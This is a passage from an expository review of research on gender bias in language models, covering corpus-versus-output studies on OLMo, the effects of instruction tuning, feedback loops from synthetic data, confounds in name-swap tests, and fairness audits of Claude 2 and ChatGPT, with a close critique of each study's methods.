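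Studies of whole stories had mixed results. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), Lucy and Bamman found that GPT-3 mainly described female characters by their appearance and associated male characters with power, while Spillner found that ChatGPT over-represented women in female-dominated fields but also in some male-dominated ones. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) counted 172 female main characters in 360 job stories by GPT-3.5, a modest skew towards men. Without access to the training text, nobody could tell how much of the bias in these stories came from the corpus and how much from instruction tuning.

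### Counting gender in the corpus and the output

The developers of OLMo 7B published both the model and its training corpus, Dolma. Thaler and colleagues used this to compare the two directly. They measured women's share of each occupation in the corpus as follows:

1. They searched Dolma for documents that mention each of 220 occupations and took a sample of 100,000 documents per occupation.
2. They split the documents into sentences and looked for those that contain both the occupation and a gender word, such as "she", "he" or "father".
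3. They divided the number of women's words in these sentences by the total number of gender words.

To measure the base model's output, the team wrote 23 openings for each occupation. Thirteen were neutral (such as "On a typical day, the plumber"), five flattering and five unflattering. The model continued each opening 50 times under each of four sampling settings, producing about a million texts. The team classed a text as female if all its gender words were women's and as male if they were all men's. They discarded texts with both kinds or neither.

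On average, women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's output than in the corpus. The average distance from an equal split was 25 points in the corpus and 35 in the output. Occupations with few women in the corpus also had few in the output, and this correlation held across prompts and settings. One setting drew words in proportion to the model's full probabilities, so a preference for the most likely word does not explain women's lower share in the output.

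The fall could reflect a general surplus of men, like the one that inflated the COCO results, rather than stronger links between particular jobs and genders. Judging by the figures for each sector, both seem to contribute. Women's share fell in nearly every sector. It fell by 12.6 points among health practitioners, who include nurses, and by 14.1 points in installation and repair, but rose by 2.7 points in cleaning and household work. A general shift towards men can't explain that rise, although the cleaning sector contains only four occupations.

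A more serious problem is that the team counted words in the corpus but whole texts in the output. Suppose every text contains two gender words, each with an independent 30% chance of being a women's word. Counting words gives women a 30% share. But 9% of the texts contain only women's words, 49% only men's words and 42% both. Discarding the mixed texts gives women a share of 9 / (9 + 49), or 16%, so the counting rule alone nearly halves their share.

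The distortion is probably much smaller in practice, because short texts often follow one person and use the same pronouns throughout. But the drop is only 8.5 points, so even a small distortion could account for some of it. The study is strong evidence that the base model reproduced the pattern in its corpus, and weaker evidence that it amplified the pattern. Counting the corpus and the model's output by the same rule would make the comparison much more reliable.

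### The effect of instruction tuning

Thaler and colleagues also tested two tuned versions of the model. Developers had trained one on sample requests with answers, then trained the other further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the change in women's share relative to the corpus, in percentage points.

| Sector | Base model | Tuned on sample answers | Also tuned on preferences |
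|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Cleaning and household work | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average of all occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

Tuning raised women's share much more in science and engineering than in manual work, so the stereotype of builders and mechanics as men partly survived. The average distance from an equal split was 21 points after the first stage of tuning. After the second it was 25, the same as in the training corpus, Dolma, but women now predominated in most occupations instead of men.

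The team suggests that the tuning data caused the change. In the sample answers, 39% of the gender words that appeared with occupations were women's words, a more even balance than in Dolma. But simple copying can't explain the change, because installation and repair leaned slightly towards women in those answers, at 52%, yet it was the only sector where the first tuned model had a lower share of women than the corpus.

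The explanation for the second stage is more persuasive. Words for men outnumbered words for women in both the preferred and the rejected answers, but the average imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Because this training favours the preferred answers over the rejected ones, a model can learn to write about women more often even though men predominate in both. The researchers did not test this by changing the answers and retraining the model.

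They also had to give the models different prompts. The base model received an opening to continue, while the tuned models received instructions such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". This change in wording may account for part of the 19-point rise between the base model and the first tuned one. The further rise of 16.6 points is better evidence that tuning had an effect, because both tuned models received the same prompts.

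### Newer OLMo models

Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through four stages of training. They asked it for stories of up to 300 words about people in 15 occupations, without stating a gender. Another language model then inferred each main character's gender. It was correct 90.5% of the time on separate stories where the character's gender was known.

The researchers compared the odds of a female character, meaning the number of women per man. The odds were 2.31 times the base model's after tuning on sample answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14 times after training on problems with checkable answers. The following table applies these factors to two occupations.

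| Women's share, base model | After sample answers | After preferences | After checkable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |

Women become more common in both occupations, but the second remains mostly male. In the actual stories, the odds of a woman varied much more between occupations than between training stages. Across all stages, those odds were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The first increase, from the base model to the sample answers, is well established, but the later increases are less certain because the margins of error for the three factors overlap widely.

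The sample answers do not explain the jump, since they contained only 7.7% more women's words than men's, and most of their mentions of occupations were associated with men. The tuning data are therefore even weaker evidence of simple copying for OLMo 3 than for the older model.

The older base model under-represented women relative to the US workforce, while OLMo 3's base model over-represented them in nearly all of 84 occupations. This difference may reflect different training data, but the prompts also differed, since the OLMo 3 prompt invited the model to fill in details such as a name, gender and ethnicity. Gadhia and colleagues did not count gender words in the pretraining corpus, so their results can't show whether the base model amplified a skew in it.

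The increase in stories about women came with little increase in their variety. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than those about men. By the final stage, variety had risen by 0.84 standard deviations for men and 0.13 for women, which left stories about women about half a standard deviation less varied than stories about men.

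### When models acquire stereotypes

To find out when such associations form, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. They used sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. For each pair, they calculated how strongly the training text supported the stereotype:

difference in PMI = PMI(group word, stereotyped word) − PMI(group word, opposite word)

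They counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. Then they checked whether a model favoured the stereotyped sentence more strongly when this difference was larger. They adjusted for word frequency and sentence length, since either could create a false match.

An untrained model showed no such relationship. The relationship became consistently significant after 2,000 training steps in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it remained fairly stable through instruction tuning. This is direct evidence that models reproduce associations from their own corpora. As with the word vectors, though, a correlation can't show whether the models amplify those associations.

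Stereotype scores also rose early, mostly in the first 7% of pretraining for the smallest OLMo 2 model. But the untrained model already preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, and the figure averaged about 62% between steps 13,000 and 22,000. A model with random parameters has learned nothing about women or men, so the initial 7 points above an even split must come from something else, such as sentence length. A researcher who treated 50% as neutral would attribute about 12 points to training, when training added only about 5.

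Yahia and colleagues also looked for the source of the preference inside models with 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. They added random noise to the vector for the group word, which disrupted the preference, and then restored one internal state at a time to see how much of the preference returned. With P for the model's average preference for the stereotyped sentence,

share recovered = (P after restoring − P with noise) / (P originally − P with noise)

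In both a base model and its tuned version, states from the other model restored the preference about as well as the model's own states did, so tuning apparently left the associations in place. This fits the results from the stories, where tuning greatly increased the number of women but had less effect on which jobs were most male.

Late changes to Pythia's training text altered the models' answers, so the researchers go too far in concluding that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Among 25 models that differed only in their training data, removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of sentences.

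Tuned models may also continue to use associations that they condemn when people use them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate whether a man or a woman at a hospital was the doctor. Both models combined background rates with new evidence about as well as people did, but they condemned a person who reasoned the same way more strongly than human participants did. Similarly, chat models that reject stereotypes when asked directly can still have hidden associations.

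### The effect of model design

If two kinds of model learn different associations from the same corpus, differences in training text can't explain why. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, compared 81 n-gram models with 162 small transformers. An n-gram model predicts a word from how often it followed the preceding few words in the corpus. A 6-gram model, for example, uses the preceding five. A transformer, the design behind current language models, can draw on all the earlier words in a passage and learns how much weight to give each one.

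The team trained the models on Wikipedia text, in some cases with up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences added. A model's score, which pools nine kinds of bias including gender, is the share of CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. These are the average scores for n-gram models trained only on Wikipedia, with two methods of handling word sequences absent from the corpus.

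| Method | 2-gram | 4-gram | 6-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.506 | 0.406 | 0.257 |
| Kneser-Ney | 0.498 | 0.489 | 0.488 |

Kabir and colleagues suggest that the low scores show either a bias against stereotypes or instability. A likelier explanation is that many pairs were tied. The Laplace method adds 1 to every count:

P(word | preceding words) = (count of the whole sequence + 1) / (count of the preceding words + V)

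If the preceding five words never occurred together in the corpus, every possible next word gets the same probability, 1/V, where V is the number of words in the vocabulary. Two sentences of equal length made up of such sequences therefore have the same probability. The score counts a tie as a preference against the stereotype, so if 49% of the pairs were tied and the rest split evenly, it would be about 0.26 even though the model had no preference. Kneser-Ney falls back on shorter sequences, which makes ties rare, and its scores stayed close to 0.5.

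When trained only on Wikipedia, the transformers scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on average, and the number of layers and attention heads made no significant difference. The team describes them as resilient to bias, but a score near 0.5 may also mean that a small model has not learned enough to recognize a stereotype. Among transformers with standard attention, the average score rose from 0.42 to 0.48 after the researchers added a third of the stereotyped sentences, which made up a tiny fraction of the corpus. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that training data affects these models' bias than that their design protects them from it.

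*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter models Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 used more words for warmth and cooperation in stories about female characters than in stories about male characters, in every language tested. Qwen associated intellect more with male characters, especially in Arabic and Russian. A smaller model showed less difference between the genders, but its stories were so generic that the researchers attributed this to limited ability rather than fairness.

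### Age and experience

Gender associations can also distort traits other than occupation. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied age, which can be checked against official records. US census data show no systematic age gap between women and men in the workforce, but the team found that online images and videos presented women as younger.

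The same pattern appeared in language models. The researchers placed 3,495 occupations and social roles on two scales in GPT-2 Large, one from female to male and one from young to old. The correlation between the scales was 0.87, so roles the model associated with men also tended to be associated with older people. For example, "chairman of the board" ranked as older and more male than "intern". Eight other models gave similar results.

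The team then tested ChatGPT, using the model GPT-4o mini in June 2024. They chose 16 women's and 16 men's names that were similar in popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and perceived age. For each name and each of 54 occupations, ChatGPT wrote 20 résumés, or 34,560 in total. The résumés for women differed from those for men as follows:

- the applicants were 1.6 years younger;
- they had graduated 1.3 years more recently;
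- they had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

These comparisons hold occupation constant, so the gaps do not arise from women appearing in junior jobs. The gaps also do not depend on the particular names, since the men were still 1.3 years older when ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender itself. ChatGPT made applicants with women's names younger, and those with men's names older, than applicants in résumés it wrote without a name or gender. The gap in experience matters most if an employer uses such résumés or screens them with the same model.

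The paper calls this amplification, which is fair relative to the census, where there is no systematic age gap. Relative to other sources, the same 1.6-year gap could count as dampening. Female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than male ones in photographs from the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger in those from Wikipedia. Neither set of photographs represents ChatGPT's training text, and the team could not inspect that text, so the study shows that ChatGPT's output differs from the workforce but not whether it exaggerates any gap in the training text.

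### Models that learn from their own output

Developers increasingly use text written by models to train other models. The retraining experiments on images showed that a skew can grow in this way, but it could also settle at a level characteristic of the model. A simple equation describes the second possibility:

b(t + 1) = b(t) + r × [m − b(t)]

Here b(t) is the skew after t rounds, m is the model's own level, and r is the fraction of the remaining distance to m that the skew covers in each round. After t rounds, the distance from m is (1 − r)^t times its starting value. The skew moves towards m whether it starts above or below it.

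Suppose a model's own level is 70% men among engineers and r is 0.5. The first two columns of figures below show how the share changes from different starting points. The last column shows what happens when developers instead train a new model each round, and each new model adds 3 points to the skew in its data.

| Round | Own level of 70%, start at 60% | Own level of 70%, start at 80% | 3 points added each round |
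|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 66% |
| 3 | 68.8% | 71.3% | 69% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% | 90% |

After three rounds, the two processes that began at 60% have almost the same result. After ten, one has stopped rising and the other has reached 90%. So a short experiment from a low starting point can't distinguish a stable level from continuing growth.

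Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, started from both low and high levels of gender bias. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model, 50 prompts such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". The model produced five new texts from each prompt, and these became the prompts for the next round. The researchers never retrained the model.

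A text counted as biased if its embedding was much closer to male-associated examples than to female-associated ones, or the reverse. The table shows the share of biased texts in each round.

| Starting level | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 | +36% |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 | −26% |
| High | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 | −26% |

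The team concludes that the bias was moving towards a stable level between 0.11 and 0.13. The directions of change fit this conclusion, but the sizes do not fit the simple equation well. The low and medium results together imply a level of 0.119, with a quarter of the original distance from it left after three rounds. On that basis, the high start should have ended at 0.157, but it ended at 0.203. The medium and high starts both fell by 26%, as one would also expect if the bias were shrinking towards zero.

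Only the low starting share of 0.080 suggests that the level is above zero, and that share is just four prompts out of 50. If the measure had classed six prompts as biased, the 36% rise would have been a 9% fall.

A second measure was the share of texts containing gender words that paired a gender with a stereotyped occupation. This share rose by 71% from the low start, to 0.342, and by 24% from the medium start, to 0.579. It fell by 1% from the high start, to 0.535. All three values are well above the level of about 0.12 on the first measure, so any stable level depends on how the researchers define bias.

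Kattamuri and colleagues also tried adding gender-swapped prompts, such as "male nurse" and "female engineer", an approach based on counterfactual data augmentation. A classifier trained on the resulting texts had a gap of 0.018 between its predicted probabilities for men and women, compared with 0.207 without the swaps. This 91% reduction is hard to interpret because, without the swaps, the gap was largest for the prompts with the least initial bias (0.424) and smallest for those with the most (0.057), whereas a measure of inherited bias should increase with initial bias.

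In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of steady growth in political bias rather than gender bias. In their experiments with GPT-2, text became progressively more right-leaning over successive generations. They wanted to know whether this was a side effect of model collapse, the loss of quality when developers train models carelessly on generated text. The main cause of collapse is sampling error. A finite sample of text leaves out some rare words and ideas, so the next model never learns them.

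The team's simulations showed that bias can intensify even without sampling error. In GPT-2, bias kept growing under methods that reduced collapse, and bias and collapse were associated with different sets of neurons. A developer who prevents collapse therefore can't assume that bias has stopped growing. The earlier experiment on generated biographies gave less clear results for gender, because the gap between women and men sometimes shrank again as the model deteriorated.

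The two studies reached different conclusions about whether bias normally grows, but they tested different processes. Gemma stayed fixed throughout, so its own level of bias, if it had one, could not change. When developers retrain a model on its output, that level can shift with each generation, as in the last column of the example. Three rounds of prompting are too few to establish a stable level even for a fixed model, and a trend in political bias may not carry over to gender. Researchers could test both accounts by retraining a model for many rounds, starting once from text with more gender skew than the model's own output and once from text with less.

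## What a first name signals to a model, from 2020

Name-swap tests treat a difference in how a model responds to "John" and "Mary" as a gender difference, but names also suggest ethnicity, age, class and nationality, and some bring a famous person to mind. Names also differ in how often they appear in a model's training text and in how many pieces the model splits them into. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much these other differences affect the results.

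### Ethnicity, class, nationality and age

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers what they inferred from 30 full names, such as Emily Walsh and Jamal Washington. The volunteers recognized the intended gender in 97.3% of their ratings and the intended race in all of them. They rated the Black names as lower in social status 56% of the time and never rated the white names that way. They assumed that 95% of the Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad. The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what the public would infer.

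Four language models also recognized the intended race every time, but they disagreed about class. One rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while another rated none that way. The same pair of names can therefore signal class to one model and not to another.

Such signals distort a gender comparison when they differ between the women's and men's names. For example, a test that compares Dorothy with Jayden also compares two generations. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tried to separate the effects. They asked five small open models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a person going to a 20th high school reunion. The names were among the 500 most popular for girls or boys in the 1980s or the 2010s.

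All five models preferred women's names, with odds 1.3 to 2.2 times those for men's names. All five also preferred more popular names, four preferred names from the 1980s, and three preferred names associated with white people. The preference for 1980s names is partly sensible, since several sentences described middle-aged people. The order of the names mattered more than any of these traits. The odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second, so a test that always put the man's name first would have found a large, false preference for men.

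### Famous people with the same name

Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that some language models treat a first name as a reference to a public figure. They gave the 2019 model GPT-2 XL four openings that ended with a first name. The table shows the probability that the next word was the surname of a politician with that first name.

| Name and surname | Name alone | "A new report from CNN says that…" | "A newly published biography of…" | "I want to introduce you to my best friend,…" |
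|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald → Trump | 70.8% | 99.0% | 93.2% | 34.1% |
| Hillary → Clinton | 80.9% | 91.6% | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| Bernie → Sanders | 66.8% | 95.9% | 84.8% | 24.9% |

A reader would expect "Trump" after "Donald" in a news report, but not in an introduction to a friend. How often a model produces the expected surname depends partly on its training text. When the prompt opened like a news report, GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web pages, gave the expected surname for 62% of the people from recent news. An earlier model trained on fiction did so for 7%.

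The association also affected longer texts. The researchers had each model complete "Donald is a" and similar openings 50 times per name. They then removed the names and trained classifiers to distinguish between texts about two people of the same gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for GPT-2 XL was 0.55, but "Bernie" scored 0.97 and "Donald" 0.92. The texts about Donald were also unusually negative, but those about Alice were more negative, so an association with a famous politician is not the only possible reason for negative text.

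In a final experiment, Shwartz and colleagues swapped the two names in short reading-comprehension questions. Both names always had the same gender, yet the swap changed 7% to 16% of the answers, depending on the model. A tester who swapped a man's name with a woman's could easily mistake such changes for gender bias, so same-gender swaps provide a baseline for comparison. Models trained on a different task, with many examples of interchangeable names, changed at most 2.5% of their answers.

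### Rare names and split names

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and a tokenizer splits any word outside it into smaller pieces. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which is often a single token, and the rarer "Emilee", which becomes "Emi" and "lee". The model receives "Emily" as one familiar unit but has to combine two pieces for "Emilee", even though a person would see two spellings of the same name.

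Women's first names are more often rare in training text than men's, and more often split into several tokens. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 US first names in four models. They classed each name by the gender and racial group in which it was most common. The figures below are for Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text, and for BERT's tokenizer.

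| Names | Median number of appearances in Wikipedia | Share kept as one token by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men's | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men's | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| White women's | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Black women's | 1,566 | 8.1% |

Wolfe and Caliskan then placed every name in the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and compared each name's vectors across them. In all four models, the vectors of rare names changed less from sentence to sentence, so the models seem to adapt these names less to context. They attributed this to overfitting to the few contexts in which rare names appear in the training data. But part of the evidence came from a programming error. After correcting it in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) could no longer show that a name's frequency was related to how much its vector changed between layers of the model. The erratum does not withdraw the comparison across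 sentences.

The relationship between rarity and stereotypes is less consistent. In BERT, rarer names from minority groups were closer to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness, but the correlation was −0.02 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words. BERT associated common female names more strongly with family than with career, while GPT-2 showed almost no such pattern. A tester therefore can't assume that rare names always exaggerate bias or always hide it.

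An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested whether the number of pieces a tokenizer splits a name into could explain why models treat names differently. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, then put 686 names into the questions. For each name and each of 736 words, they recorded how often wrong answers containing that word misled the model. When the question was about Nichelle, for example, wrong answers containing "violent" misled it 183 times out of 5,457.

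The researchers then used a simple classifier to predict a name's group from these rates. If the model treated the groups alike, the classifier would be right about half the time. Among names with the same number of pieces, it could usually tell names apart by race and gender, often almost perfectly. It could also distinguish one-piece names from split names of the same race and gender. It failed in some cases, such as separating one-piece names of Asian women from those of Asian men.

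Race, gender and splitting therefore each seem to matter, but the study has two limitations. First, An and Rudinger grouped the names by race, gender and number of tokens, but not by frequency, so some of the apparent effect of splitting may come from rarity. Frequency produced only weak clusters in their plots, however. Second, high accuracy shows that two groups differ consistently, but it doesn't measure how much they differ. An and Rudinger found weaker effects in RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names differently. "Nancy" is one token in BERT but "N" and "ancy" in the other two.

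They also retrained BERT with counterfactual data augmentation, so that names from every group appeared equally often in the questions. This hardly helped, which suggests that the model had learned much of the difference before it was trained on the questions.

Current tokenizers still keep men's names whole more often than women's. Nayeem and Rafiei checked nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter rolls against 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 49.8% of the men's names were kept whole by at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of the women's. After adjustment for length and for the number of voters with each name, the odds of being kept whole were 3.36 times as high for men's names. But voter counts don't measure how often a name appears in a training corpus, so the surplus of men in many corpora could account for some of the remaining gap.

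The researchers also compared 200 pairs of one-piece and split names, matched on race, gender, frequency and length. Partway through its computation, the model Qwen3-4B gave more weight to words suggesting competence when a job applicant had a one-piece name. The difference was much smaller in Llama 3.1. Averaged across three models, the difference reversed by the final stage, where a model produces its answer. So splitting a name can affect how a model processes it without giving one-piece names a consistent advantage in the answers.

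Bhetwal and colleagues saw little effect of token count on which names their models chose. They tested only popular names, however, so they could not show much about rare ones.

### How a frequency effect can look like a gender effect

Suppose a program scores job applications and ignores gender, but gives 70 points to applicants whose names are one token and 60 to the rest. The table shows the results four tests would give, using BERT's shares of one-token names for the two random samples.

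| Names in the test | Men's average | Women's average | Apparent gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common men's names (one token), rare women's names (split) | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| White names chosen at random | 66.2 | 63.1 | 3.1 |
| Black names chosen at random | 65.6 | 60.8 | 4.8 |
| One-piece names for both genders | 70 | 70 | 0 |

In the first test, the measured 10-point preference for men is due entirely to the choice of names. In the second test, adding more randomly chosen names would not remove the 3.1-point gap, but only make it more statistically significant.

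van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found a real case of this problem in a study of race. They trained word vectors on tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and measured racial bias in each area's vectors with the WEAT. Areas whose vectors looked more prejudiced also had higher average scores on the Implicit Association Test, with a correlation of 0.23. Once the researchers accounted for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The embeddings had placed rare words nearer to negative ones, so text from areas with few Black residents looked more hostile.

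A frequency effect can still harm women. If the imaginary program handled real applications, more women than men would lose ten points because of their names. An and Rudinger similarly argue that splitting would not excuse unequal treatment even if it caused all of it. Researchers can use matched names to test whether a system reacts to gender itself, but they need a representative sample of applicants to find out whether women end up with lower scores.

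The second question requires a sample of people rather than of distinct names. In a century of Israeli records, names that occurred more than 100 times made up 2.93% of distinct names but belonged to 91% of the population. A random sample from a list of distinct names would therefore contain mostly names that few people have.

### Choosing names for a test

Using many names for each gender keeps a single name, such as Donald or Hillary, from determining the result. The names also need to be similar in frequency, length, ethnicity and typical age, and testers should check how many tokens each name is split into by the tokenizer of the model they are testing. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), an audit of a search method, used 30 women's and 30 men's names, but BERT-style tokenization split 16 of the 18 Black names and only 8 of the 18 white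 ones. The paper acknowledges that this partly confounds race with splitting. It also compares "Emily" with invented names such as "Zephyrox", and "dedicated" with "committed", to help show how much results change for reasons other than gender or race.

Birth records alone are not enough to choose names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan found with "Maurice" and "Jerome". A name meant to signal race may also signal education, income or citizenship, so Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, recommend names that researchers have already tested in surveys. Because models can infer class from names differently than people do, a tester should also ask the model what it infers from each name.

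Another safeguard is to repeat the test with the gender stated outright. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, explicit descriptions and past conversations as signals of a user's gender. They asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for medical, legal and salary advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals gave clearly opposite gender gaps. A test with only one signal would have differed from the majority on the direction of the gap 22.6% of the time, although tests using names never did.

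Names can also be too weak a signal. In the same study's tests of race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when the prompt stated their race, but in only 9% to 36% when it gave a first name. So when a test finds no difference between names, the model may have failed to infer race or gender from them. Gender is a more plausible cause of a gap that appears with both names and stated genders than of one that appears with names alone. But stating gender makes a test less realistic, since few job applicants describe themselves as "a female".

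### Whether names can stand for gender

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that names do not reliably show anyone's gender or race. They cite a study of nearly 20,000 authors in which programs that guess these traits from names had overall error rates from 4.6% to 86%. Such programs often misclassify transgender people and usually have no category for people who are neither women nor men. Many Chinese names also lose their gender association when written in the Latin alphabet.

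This is a strong objection to using names to count the women in a profession, for example, because the researcher makes claims about real people without asking them. It is weaker against a name-swap test, which usually involves invented people and measures how a model responds to a name. If a hiring program scores "Emily" below "Greg", it has treated the two names differently, whatever any real Emily's gender is. Gautam and colleagues accept research into what models associate with names, including whether they associate "Marius" with "he". They are more reluctant to accept invented people whose names stand for a gender, because this reinforces the assumption that names reveal identity.

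That reply doesn't make a list of names valid everywhere. Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Germans associate "Kevin" with a lower social class, and names in South India often indicate caste. Most of the experiments above used American names and racial categories, so their results may not apply to a system that screens applicants in Milan or Chennai. A test there would need local names and a survey of what local people infer from them.

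## Name-swap tests by developers and regulators, from 2023

The substitution tests of 2018 used short sentences that researchers wrote for the purpose. From 2023, chatbot companies applied the same method to decisions and requests that people might bring to their products. Also in 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires bias audits of hiring software. These audits compare how often a system selects real women and men, and do not involve swapping names.

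### Seventy decisions by Claude 2

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. They wanted to find discrimination in uses that might not exist yet, so they generated the test cases with a language model:

1. The model listed 96 kinds of decision about a person.
2. For each one, it wrote a paragraph about the person that ended in a yes-or-no question, with blanks for age, race and gender. "Yes" was supposed to be the better outcome for the person.
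3. The researchers discarded 26 of the paragraphs, mostly borderline or badly constructed ones. The remaining 70 ranged from job offers, loans and parole to backstage passes.
4. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 questions.

In another version, they left out race and gender and gave the person's age and a name, such as Jalen Washington.

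The team recorded the probability p that Claude would answer "yes" instead of "no". They then compared each group with a baseline, on average across the decisions:

score = log [p / (1 − p)] for the group − log [p / (1 − p)] for the baseline

The baseline was a white man aged 60. Scores were in log-odds, so a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. This scale keeps a preference visible even in decisions that Claude nearly always approves.

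Claude favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It was less likely to say "yes" to people over 60 than to younger people. When only a name indicated race and gender, the preferences were much smaller, though statistically significant for every group except Black people. Claude may have reacted less to names because names signal race and gender less clearly, or because explicit labels prompted it to compensate. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

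Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The people who rated Claude's answers during training may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or Claude may have overgeneralized from training meant to counter racism and sexism. The second explanation fits the OLMo results, in which instruction tuning shifted stories towards women, but nobody retrained Claude to test it.

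The test cases also had flaws. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human raters saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios. In two others, the question was whether to block someone's calls or suspend someone's account, so "no" was clearly the better outcome for that person. A preference for women in those cases would count as a preference against them. But two scenarios out of 70 are too few to explain the overall pattern, and Tamkin and colleagues found differences in the same directions when they rewrote the questions in other styles. Emotional wording made the differences larger, and a formal list of facts made them smaller.

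Adding an instruction to the prompt removed most of the differences. One version told Claude that the law prohibited considering protected characteristics, and asked it to decide as if it had seen a profile without them. The average score across groups fell to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 54%. The new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so Claude was not simply giving everyone the same answer.

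Such instructions do not always work. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to judge job applicants fairly or to explain their reasoning. Neither request consistently reduced the gender differences. The fairness request was vaguer than the legal warning given to Claude, which may partly explain why the results differed.

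### Users' names in ChatGPT

People ask chatbots for help with an email or a story more often than for decisions such as whether to grant parole, and the chatbot may know the user's name from the draft or an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) calls equal treatment of these users "first-person fairness", as opposed to fairness towards third parties such as loan applicants.

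The researchers studied how ChatGPT's answers to real requests depended on the user's name. They compared answers to the same request for names associated with women and men, and with four racial or ethnic groups. The study covered six models and 66 tasks in nine domains. In one harmless difference, an older version of ChatGPT answered "hi" with "Hey Jack!" for one user and "Hi Jill!" for another.

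A request like "Write a story" has no correct answer, so someone has to judge whether a difference between two answers reflects a harmful stereotype. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, do this, which also meant they didn't have to read private conversations. To check its judgments, they also had people rate a set of public conversations. GPT-4o agreed with the human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, and less often on race. It also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, but it may have been worse at recognizing them.

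Even 90% agreement allows serious error when stereotypes are rare. If 100 of 100,000 pairs of answers contain a harmful stereotype, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pairs would raise 999 false alarms, about ten times the number of real cases. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting the number of pairs that appear to run against the stereotype from the number that appear to fit it, since random mistakes should be equally common in both groups. OpenAI designed its study to measure differences beyond those expected by chance, but a grader that consistently misses a subtle stereotype would still make the measured rate too low.

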